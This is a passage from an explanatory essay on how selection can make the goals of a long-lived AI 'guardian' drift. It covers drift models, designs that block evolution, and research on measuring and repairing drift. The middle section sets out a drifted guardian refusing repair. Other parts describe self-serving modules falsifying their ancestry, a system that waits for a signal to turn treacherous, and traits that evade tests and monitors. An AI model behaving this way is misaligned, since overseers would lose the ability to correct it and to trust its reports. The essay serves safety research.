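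In their model, the agent can earn between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and it multiplies the value of each further step into the future by a discount factor *γ*. The most value it can expect is therefore 1/(1 − *γ*). If each choice can fall short of the best by up to *ε*, the agent's possible loss of future value at step *t* is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

min(*ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1), 1 / (1 − *γ*)).

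The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future, so a modification that will do great harm in 500 years may look like a tiny mistake today. Suppose that the guardian takes one step a year, *γ* is 0.99 and *ε* is 0.01. The most it can expect is 100 units, so each choice is within one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Ignoring the constant factor, the possible loss is about 1.5 units after 500 years, 11 after 700 and the full 100 after about 917.

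By contrast, if an agent had a slightly inaccurate utility function but always made the best choice according to it, its worst-case loss wouldn't grow with time. With the same numbers, that loss would be 2 units out of 100.

These are limits on what could go wrong, not predictions. The model allows unlimited self-modification and has no human operators to correct mistakes. The worst case would occur only if the agent's small errors were about as harmful as possible, which is unlikely if they are random. Internal selection could make the worst case more likely, because it can repeatedly favour the same kind of error.

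### How a drifted goal defends itself

Suppose that the guardian weighs people's freedom of movement against their safety, and that the weight on freedom starts at 1. Each year it changes by 0.1 percent, and nobody notices. If the changes are random, increases and decreases mostly cancel out, and after a thousand years the weight will typically have moved by about 3 percent, because the expected size of the drift grows with the square root of the number of changes. If every change is a decrease, the final weight will be

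0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 percent of the original. Random changes would typically need about a million years to move the weight that far.

Selection matters because it can give drift a direction. That might happen here if departments that ran shelters got slightly more resources whenever the guardian cared slightly less about freedom. The bias doesn't have to be strong. If 55 percent of the changes were decreases and 45 percent were increases, the weight on freedom would fall by about 10 percent in a thousand years, three times the typical random drift. But selection could keep pushing the weight down for that long only if new variants kept appearing and a lower weight kept its advantage.

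A guardian with a strong drive to preserve its goals might not prevent any of this. If it compares itself only with last year's version, it finds a difference of 0.1 percent, which could easily be smaller than its measurement error. It would then protect the new weighting as carefully as the old one.

This could also make the guardian resist repair. Suppose it has to decide whether to keep a town in shelters, which is worth 10 units of safety, or let everyone go home, which is worth 20 units of freedom. At the original weighting, it lets everyone go home, because 20 is more than 10. After 693 years the weight on freedom has halved, and from then on the guardian keeps them in the shelters. By the thousandth year, it values their freedom at only 7.4 units.

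Suppose engineers offer to restore the original weighting. For the first 693 years, this decision gives the guardian no reason to object, since it would make the same choice either way. After that, it can predict that its restored self would let the townspeople go, which it would consider a mistake by its present standard. By the thousandth year, it would judge that choice to be 2.6 units worse than the alternative. The argument from goal preservation was meant to show that the drift would stop, but it now gives the guardian a reason to refuse the repair.

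One of Bostrom's exceptions may offer a way out, because an agent can have a final goal about what its own goals should be. If the guardian's goal were to follow the weighting in its founding record, it would regard any drift from that weighting as an error and welcome correction. This would work as long as the guardian kept caring about the record, but selection could weaken that concern too. Departments that benefited from full shelters would do better if the guardian consulted the record less often or trusted them to interpret what its founders had meant by freedom.

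## Designing a system whose parts cannot evolve

A guardian whose goals have drifted may refuse repair, so preventing the drift is safer than relying on the guardian to correct it. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, heredity and unequal success, so a design that completely removed any one of them would stop it.

Some biologists now treat AI in general this way. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in open environments. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) responds that regulators who want to control replication, control heredity or reshape selection first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to justify intervening. The guardian's designers need such a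 measure too, because few practical designs completely remove any of the conditions for evolution, and what remains may be enough for selection to occur.

### Preventing variation

Engineers have considered this problem for physical machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend that such machines copy their designs strictly and never mix them. Each machine could carry a checksum, a short number calculated from its instructions that almost any change to them would alter, and stop building if the number no longer matches the instructions. They also helped draft guidelines for molecular manufacturing, which advise developers to encrypt a machine's instructions so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint.

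Encryption of this kind would turn the smooth fitness landscape of the guardian's parts into a rugged one, because a small error would break a part instead of slightly changing its behavior. Without encryption, if a flipped bit lowered a forecaster's alarm threshold from 80 percent to 79, the forecaster would still work and would raise the alarm slightly more often, so selection could act on the difference. In an encrypted file, the same flipped bit would produce gibberish, and the forecaster wouldn't start.

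*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) starts from error correction, which repairs damage after it occurs, and argues that an institution run by AI could keep its goals for millions of years. In the simplest method, several computers carry out each step of a calculation and pass on the most common answer. If each computer is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong at most about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Because a few extra computers reduce errors so much, the hardware for each operation has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion would roughly double it. Storage needs even less, since good codes achieve a tiny error rate with a small fixed proportion of extra space.

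This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every computer in a building at once, so the guardian would also have to keep copies in many places.

Even perfect error correction guarantees only that computers store and run the guardian's programs as written. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that error correction does not prevent changes that arise when a system processes data correctly. If a routine revision produces an alarmist forecaster, error correction will keep its copies exact. It may even make alarmists more common, by preventing the copying errors that would otherwise turn some of them back into accurate forecasters.

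Fixed code would also rule out the revisions, but the designers would have to fix more than the models. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a coding agent whose model never changes while its harness, the procedure the model follows, evolves. The system scores variants of the harness by how many programming problems they solve, keeps the higher-scoring ones and merges those with complementary strengths. A guardian with fixed models could evolve in the same way through its settings, tools and instructions.

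Freezing everything would make the guardian less adaptable. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that changing environments are a fundamental challenge for monolithic models because such models can't generate heritable variation. Freitas and Merkle expect that machines that can evolve will gain abilities faster than centrally planned ones, and describe this advantage as a temptation that designers should resist.

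A less drastic rule would allow changes only after a check. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that for every new skill, an institution could look for the smallest change to a trusted system that supplies it, then test the result thoroughly. If the check takes four weeks and infections double every week, there will be sixteen times as many infections before the guardian can use a new forecasting method. Checks also miss small differences. In the earlier example, about 400 results were enough to reveal a forecaster's bias of 1 percent, but a bias of 0.1 percent would take about 40,000, or 110 years of daily forecasts.

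### Preventing heredity

A successful part can't pass on its advantage if the system builds every new part from a trusted source. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a machine contains no description of itself and can build a copy only by following instructions transmitted from outside. *Robot Evolution*, on the ethics of robots that evolve, recommends that they reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit their numbers, test each new robot and halt the process with a kill switch.

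The guardian's equivalent would be a library of approved programs. The scheduler would start every forecaster from this library and delete the forecaster after use. Any change that made a forecaster successful would be lost with it, much as a mutation in a skin cell is lost when the body dies.

Parts can still inherit traits that are not in the official instructions. Freitas and Merkle relay a warning about a robot arm whose defect causes the same defect in every arm it builds. The defect spreads even though the blueprint is correct, much as a prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins misfold. In the guardian, a subagent could likewise pass on its defects if it configured its successor or chose the cases on which engineers tested it. An inspector would therefore have to check how the guardian builds a part as well as which file it uses.

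A central library would also be slow for distant parts to use, since a station near Neptune would wait eight hours for a program it requested. It would be dangerous too, because one mistake in it would reach every part that used it.

The largest drawback is the loss of experience. Freitas and Merkle consider a machine less safe the more it can learn from its surroundings and the more memory it can pass to its offspring, which suggests that the guardian's parts should have no private memory. Developers are moving in the opposite direction. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which a small group of parent agents share records of their tasks and past changes to themselves when proposing improvements. The paper's own method draws on successes and failures across the whole population. It produced stronger agents with less computing, which is the kind of gain a designer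 gives up by forbidding inherited records.

### What a reset erases

Periodic resets let parts learn for a while before the system restores a saved version. Suppose that a variant has a 1 percent advantage and the guardian restores its original forecasters every 100 rounds, or about every four days if rounds are hourly. Between resets the variant grows by a factor of

1.01^100 ≈ 2.7.

A variant that starts as one part in a million of the population reaches fewer than three parts in a million before the reset wipes it out. Without resets, it would make up half of the population after 1,390 rounds.

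The interval between restorations has to be short enough for the fastest-growing variant that is likely to appear. With a 10 percent advantage, a variant would grow nearly 14,000-fold in 100 rounds and reach 1.4 percent of the population. Each restoration also has to use the original version, because last week's backup would contain the variants that existed then.

A reset also erases useful discoveries. If a forecaster found a better way to predict floods and gained the same 1 percent advantage, its method would grow 2.7-fold and then disappear. The designers would therefore be tempted to preserve some lessons across resets, perhaps in a file of notes that the restored forecasters read before they start work, but the file would reintroduce heredity. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the inheritance of acquired improvements as a separate "Lamarckian" mechanism to study how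 it affects the speed of adaptation.

Whether a variant survives depends on how much of it the notes bring back. Suppose the share of restored forecasters that adopt the variant's habit is a fixed fraction of the share that had it just before the reset. The variant grows 2.7-fold between resets, so it dies out if that fraction is below 37 percent and spreads if it is above. At 50 percent, a variant that began as one in a million would reach a tenth of the population in about five months and eventually level off at 41 percent, both measured just before a reset. If the guardian reset its forecasters every 50 rounds instead, the notes could bring back up to 61 percent and the variant still wouldn't spread.

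These are the kind of measurable thresholds Rana and Singh want, but the engineers would need good estimates of the advantage and the carry-over. They could reduce the carry-over by keeping facts, such as the position of a new canal, and discarding advice. This would work less well if they trained models on the file, because data that seems neutral can also transmit a preference.

### Keeping a goal steady

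Resets have a different purpose in *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that an AI has to keep learning about the world, and that this might shift its goals if it stores them among its habits and intuitions, as people seem to. They propose limiting the power of systems that have learned a great deal and giving the most authority to systems that have hardly changed.

A written rule can't cover every new situation, so an institution could store its goal as one or more minds able to judge new situations. For a high-stakes decision, it would start several fresh copies of the original judge, tell them only what they needed to know, and present the evidence to each in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, that would be a sign of drift or of ambiguity in the goal.

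Other systems would do the daily work. The institution would often reset those that didn't need long experience to a tested state. Resetting all of them that often would make the institution incompetent, so the systems that needed experience would work under supervision. Their supervisors would check the results, but not everything that led to them, and could block anything catastrophic. Several systems with slightly different backgrounds could also decide the same question by majority vote. Testers would put copies of a system through simulated crises and, where possible, read its internal computations. If a few testers suspected that some material had corrupted the other testers, they would raise the alarm, and the institution would reset both the system and its testers.

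The guardian might use these precautions to settle a dispute over a town that a planner with fifty years' experience wants to keep in shelters. Ten fresh judges would hear the case, five considering the danger first and five the harm of confinement. If all ten would let people go home, the guardian would overrule the planner. But the judges would still rely on the forecasters for their evidence. If the forecasters were alarmist, even a perfectly preserved judge might reason well from exaggerated forecasts and keep the town in shelters. Majority voting wouldn't help, because selection pushes many systems in the same direction.

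The proposal also works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. *AGI and Lock-in* mainly considers AI of roughly human ability, and notes that an institution could avoid the problem by never improving its AI. If it wanted better systems, it could take small steps and have several testers check each decision of a slightly stronger system. The testers still couldn't simulate some situations, such as someone presenting the solution to a mathematical problem that the testers can't solve. A treacherous system could wait for such a signal, so the institution would have to supervise it whenever something unprecedented appeared.

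Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they admit that their arguments don't identify and exclude every possible source. Their case rests on reasoning about what is feasible, and nobody has tested it over even a few decades. They are most confident about a civilization that is willing to stagnate. Such a civilization could keep its systems away from an argument that repeatedly made them disagree, stop all progress in philosophy, or halt technological and social change so that no new dilemmas arose. A guardian that did this might preserve its goal perfectly but never learn how to stop a new kind of epidemic. Frequently resetting the AI systems could also be a serious wrong if their interests mattered.

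### Making success equal

Even parts that vary and pass on their differences won't evolve by selection if those differences don't affect how well they do. The simplest way to arrange this is to give every forecaster the same computing time and exactly one successor, so that one that exaggerates the danger gets no more of either than the rest.

Copying forecasters at random would prevent selection for any trait, but the forecasters would still become alike by chance. If the scheduler drew each new forecaster's predecessor by lottery in a department of a thousand, some forecasters would have several successors and others none. After about 2,000 rounds on average, or 83 days if rounds are hourly, every forecaster would descend from a single one. If that ancestor happened to be an alarmist, the whole department would be alarmist.

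Lotteries are more useful for assigning work. If the guardian assigned forecasters to rivers at random, none could gain by settling on the river that attracted the most funding. Choosing reviewers at random would also make it hard for two subagents to approve each other's inflated budgets, since each would review the other only about one time in a thousand.

Equal budgets don't account for need, though. During an epidemic, the epidemic planner would get no more computing time than the asteroid planner. The guardian could give the epidemic planner extra processors while hospital admissions were high. The planner would have to be unable to influence the admission figures, save the processors for later, pass them on or use them to make copies. If budgets returned to the same level after every round, a forecaster that gained 1 percent per round would never be more than 1 percent ahead.

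This arrangement also leaves bad forecasters in place. Someone eventually has to replace them, which reintroduces selection. Replacing them rarely, after a long and careful comparison, would make this selection slower and easier to inspect, but the guardian would rely on worse forecasts in the meantime.

### Separate services

Another approach is to avoid building a single guardian. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who had co-written the early proposals for computational markets, suggested developing advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks of limited scope and duration. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however intelligent the system is. Acquiring resources or protecting itself wouldn't improve the translation, and training for efficiency would tend to remove any planning to do either.

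Thousands of copies of the services would send their experience to a development centre rather than learn separately. The centre would train an improved version and test it before release. The copies would learn from each other's experience while still getting updates from a trusted source. Pooling experience also makes some faults much easier to detect. For example, a thousand rivers that flood independently have about ten once-in-a-century floods a year between them, so the centre could collect 400 results in 40 years.

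But competition may also select among services. Drexler says we can view learning algorithms as competitors in an evolutionary process, in which developers keep, change or discard them. He also acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that in a world of services, dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". A reader in the discussion *Drexler on AI Risk* worries that competition, especially between armies, would push people towards unsafe systems.

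Boudry again answers, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues point out in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that both sides consider uncontrolled evolution a grave threat but disagree about how near it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

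Controlling reproduction is only part of the problem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a world where people decide which AI lineages get computing resources, but the AIs design their own descendants. The development centre would be in a similar position, because it could choose the test that a new flood service had to pass but couldn't foresee every way of passing it.

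If that test rewarded reported danger, alarmism could grow from one release to the next, even though each service ran for only an hour, had no private memory and pursued no aim of its own. If each monthly release forecast 0.1 percent more danger than the last, initially accurate forecasts would be more than three times too high after a century. Bounded services therefore remove a part's reason to seek power, but selection among versions continues. Their main advantage for an inspector is having only twelve releases a year to examine, instead of a million forecasters in every round.

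### A frozen guardian and a learning one

The choice between these designs is clearest in two extreme versions of the guardian, one frozen and one learning. Engineers fix every program, model and setting of the frozen version at launch. It gives its parts equal budgets and deletes their notes after each emergency. The learning version updates its models every hour, keeps its notes for centuries, gives successful parts more resources and makes more copies of them.

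| Threat | Frozen version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Random damage | Error correction repairs almost all of it | The same, but error correction also preserves favoured variants |
| A wrong goal or hidden bug at launch | Present in every copy, so voting doesn't help | Learning may correct it or strengthen it |
| Selection among forecasters and circuits | Absent while nothing heritable can change | Possible in every round and every update |
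| Ideas that spread through notes | Limited to one emergency | Possible for centuries |
| A harmful optimizer found by a search | Possible if it still searches for programs, but it ends with the task | Possible, and the scheduler may copy it |
| A world that has changed | Worse every decade | Much less serious |

The frozen version avoids most of the threats that build up slowly inside the system, but it slowly fails as the world changes and its methods become less effective. If they became 0.5 percent less effective each year, they would be half as effective after 138 years. Its engineers would then have to update or replace it. Each update would bring back some variation, and the engineers would have to choose among possible updates, perhaps by a measure no better than the scheduler's.

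The guardian's parts can have different designs. The laws governing an asteroid's orbit won't change in a thousand years, so the department that tracks asteroids could run frozen code and lose very little. The founding record, the fresh judges and the scheduler's rule could also stay fixed unless people outside the guardian approved a change. Diseases change every year, so the epidemic department has to learn. It should therefore get the most frequent resets, the strictest limits on what its notes carry over and the largest share of the inspectors' time.

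## Measuring drift and repairing it

The epidemic department has to keep learning, so its engineers can't remove every condition for evolution and must watch for selection as it happens. A yearly test of the whole department would at best show that something had changed. To find the cause in time, the engineers need a record of where each part came from.

### A record of descent

Whenever the guardian starts a part, it should record which files it copied, what it changed, how much computing time the part gets and which scheduling rule applied. At 100 bytes per entry, hourly entries for a million parts over a thousand years would take up about 900 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen of today's largest disks. No part should be able to edit this record, because some could gain by falsifying their ancestry, as Eurisko's rule gained by being credited with discoveries.

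For each note, the record also has to list what its author had read. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how stored memory affects an agent. It separates "action drift", a change in the agent's next step, from "outcome drift", a change in security or in whether the task succeeds. The distinction is useful because a note can change many decisions without doing any harm. In the guardian, this method might show that an old note about a jammed gauge was still causing evacuations. Engineers would also need the reading lists to find out whether the note was spreading.

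Learned circuits have no separate ancestry to record, so engineers can only save the whole network at regular intervals, together with the data used for each update.

### Does the trait predict growth?

The next step is to measure traits that might matter, such as the share of effort a module spends on securing its own budget. Engineers could add up the computing time the module spends on messages to the scheduler and count the processors it reserves but leaves idle. Asking the module would be easier, but *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises most tests of drift for trusting an agent's own account of what it has done.

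Suppose the record shows a family of 100 modules that descend from one odd revision and put unusual effort into their budgets. About one in a hundred variants with no advantage reaches 100 copies by luck, so the family's size is weak evidence of an advantage. The engineers should also ignore its past growth, because that growth is why they noticed it. If luck affects copying about as much as in the standard model, they need about 40,000 new observations, each of one module in one round, for an advantage of 1 percent to be twice the typical error in their estimate. A family of 100 with that advantage would provide that many in about 160 rounds, or a week if rounds are hourly.

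Even then, roughly one harmless family in forty would look favoured by chance, and a favoured family might have succeeded because of something else it inherited. The engineers could settle this by running pairs of modules that differ only in the effort they put into their budgets, giving both the same assignments, and checking which one the scheduler copies more. The record of descent also contains the data they need to apply the Price equation.

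### How often to audit

Auditing every 930 hourly rounds would be too slow, even though a variant with a 1 percent advantage needs about that long to grow from one in a million to one in a hundred. An audit can just miss a variant that is still rare, and the investigation and repair also take time. The longest safe interval is about

ln(*L* / *d*) / *s* − *a*,

where *L* is the largest share the engineers will tolerate, *d* is the smallest share they can notice, *s* is the advantage per round and *a* is the number of rounds they need for testing and repair.

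Suppose the engineers notice any suspicious family of 100, which is one in ten thousand, and want to stop it before it reaches 1 percent. The variant needs about 460 rounds to grow that much. If testing takes 160 rounds and repair takes 50, that leaves 250 rounds, so they should audit at least every ten days.

A variant with a 10 percent advantage would spread as far in two days. Its growth would be obvious within about four rounds, but a two-day repair would use up all the remaining time. In such cases, software should suspend copying of the family immediately, before any investigation.

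### Comparing with a frozen version

Tracking families won't reveal a change that affects every part at once, as could happen if one model condensed all of the guardian's notes. Engineers can look for such changes by giving the same cases to the current system and a frozen early version. The frozen version has to be an early one because a slow drift, such as the fall of 0.1 percent a year in the weight on people's freedom, is too small to see from one year to the next. If they can detect a difference of 2 percent, a comparison with the founding version will reveal that drift in year 21.

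Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in language-model agents in a similar way. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal. Its drift score was the share of its budget invested in line with its instructions in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. Shares of 80 and 60 percent, for example, would give a drift score of 0.2.

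The team tested four models with 20 random seeds. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions lowered them substantially. In another test, agents pursued the opposite goal before having to return to their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep old investments they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. Similarly, a guardian could stop ordering people into shelters without letting out those already inside.

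The scoring rule counts a change in the right direction as zero, so random variation alone produces some apparent drift, and this flaw would matter over centuries. If two runs typically differed by 5 percentage points by chance, the average score would be 0.02 even with no drift. The guardian's engineers should count changes in both directions.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models barely drifted over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But when these models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini and could read its record, many continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered in a simulated hospital queue, so the effect depends on the task.

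An early check can also miss drift that builds up. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had instructions to skip a security check for speed, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. The model followed the instructions in every run at first, but in none by the ninth task.

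*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions. In tasks where an agent drifted at least once, it drifted in about 83 to 86 percent of runs. If the guardian's parts were as consistent, its engineers would learn more from testing new situations than from repeating old ones.

Testing a part that learns or keeps notes can change it. Engineers can avoid this by copying the part, questioning the copy and deleting it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this at several points in long coding sessions and compared the answers with those the same model gave after equally long filler text. They compared 23 models on one session, and 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3, often by the first measurement. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the session's particular history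 was probably not the cause. The shift was mainly in manner, such as naming a favourite programming language instead of denying that they had one.

These experiments follow single agents through one task or session, without any copying or selection. The same methods could show that one of the guardian's departments now chooses differently from its founding version, but only in the cases tested. They wouldn't show which of the department's parts caused the change.

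### Looking inside the model

Engineers may be able to detect some changes inside a model before they affect its behaviour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, average the internal activity in each case and subtract one average from the other. The guardian's engineers could look for an "alarmism" direction and record how far each update moved the model along it.

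However, the direction itself can change. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found usable directions after 0.22 percent of a model's initial training, and directions from early in training could still steer the finished model. But the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If a model moved ten units along the final direction, engineers measuring along the earliest would see a change of about three. If they instead extracted a new direction from every version, their measure would change along with the model. They would need to use both methods and investigate any disagreement.

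Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its default character. A model's position along this direction correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next turn, which leaves at least 73 percent of the variation unexplained. A model playing an angel was about as far from the default as one playing a demon. Engineers could use such a measure to decide which parts to examine, but not which to remove.

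Tracking only traits chosen in advance will also miss changes nobody thought of. Methods that compare two versions of a model can search more widely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and ranked them by how much they rose after training on bad advice or insecure code. One prominent feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. It rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and a test of the model's answers found no misalignment. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what fault they were looking for, and only a short period of training separated the two versions.

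After a few centuries, the guardian's models might have a completely different design from the originals. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different designs without a list of traits to look for. In a simulation where they knew the true differences, their method found more of them than earlier methods but generally raised more false alarms. The extra false alarms might be acceptable when comparing a few shared models, but not when comparing a million parts in every round.

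A measure can also become unreliable if engineers use its results to decide what survives. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to suppress unwanted traits by penalising their internal signs during training. In both, training got around the penalty, in one case by representing the trait along other directions. The paper's own method, which removed the trait directions completely, still worked after a second pass through the data.

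Removing parts that fail a test, like penalising them, favours the parts that the test misses. Suppose a test can detect 1,000 self-serving modules but misses one more. If each audit removes 90 percent of the detectable modules, only one of them is left after three audits, so half of the remaining self-serving modules are undetectable. Engineers should therefore keep some measures in reserve and never use them to decide what the scheduler copies. If the usual measure improves and a reserve measure doesn't, the parts are probably adapting to the test.

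### Telling learning from drift

A department that behaves differently from its founding version may simply know more. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested five leading models on tasks in which users revised their requests partway through. The models scored around 0.6 when the requests stayed the same, but only 0.18 to 0.26 in the hardest version of the test. An agent that stuck to the first request would do badly on this test, even though comparing it with its starting point would show no drift.

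Internal comparisons are ambiguous too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 7 to 27 percent of features shifted after training on either good or harmful examples, and that most of them seemed unrelated to alignment. Counting changed features would therefore not distinguish a better epidemic model from a corrupted one.

One way to tell learning from drift is to give the planner's frozen founding version the facts it lacks. Suppose the current planner wants to evacuate a village that the founding version would leave alone. If the founding version agrees once engineers tell it about a new canal, the planner has learned something. If it still disagrees after understanding what the canal does, the two versions probably weigh safety and freedom differently. The engineers would have to get these facts from gauges and surveys rather than from forecasters,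 because alarmist forecasters could mislead both versions.

Using the founding version as the reference won't work where it can't understand the situation, such as an outbreak that calls for a kind of medicine nobody had imagined at launch. The engineers could freeze a new version every fifty years and use the oldest one that understands the case. But each new reference might already have drifted, so they should first check it against the founding version on old cases whose right answers haven't changed.

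### Removal, retraining and restoration

Removal suits parts with a clear line of descent. It has to include their source files and any notes that would recreate them, and it has to be thorough. If a variant with a 1 percent advantage had 10,000 copies and engineers missed 100, it would be back to 10,000 in about 19 days.

Engineers can't cut out a learned circuit as easily, but they may be able to retrain the model. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Retraining it on secure code for 35 steps reduced those answers to 0.1 percent, and the same number of steps on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced them to 0.5 percent. In a broader test, some kinds of bad behaviour didn't fully return to their original levels. The fault was recent and deliberately induced, so the study is weak evidence that retraining would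 remove a bias that had built up over centuries.

Retraining might not be the right repair. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* distinguishes agents that have lost their goal from those that still have it but connect it to the wrong object. Reminding a flood planner of its goal might help if the goal had dropped out of its working notes, but not if the planner still had the goal and was protecting the wrong village.

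Restoring a saved version of a part removes faults that engineers can't locate. As with a routine reset, though, the notes that help the restored part catch up can also bring the faults back. The results on inherited drift suggest that those notes should leave out the history of its predecessor's decisions.

After any of these repairs, the engineers should keep watching for the same trait. If a new family with that trait starts to grow, the scheduler is probably still rewarding it, and they should change the scheduler's rule before removing anything else.
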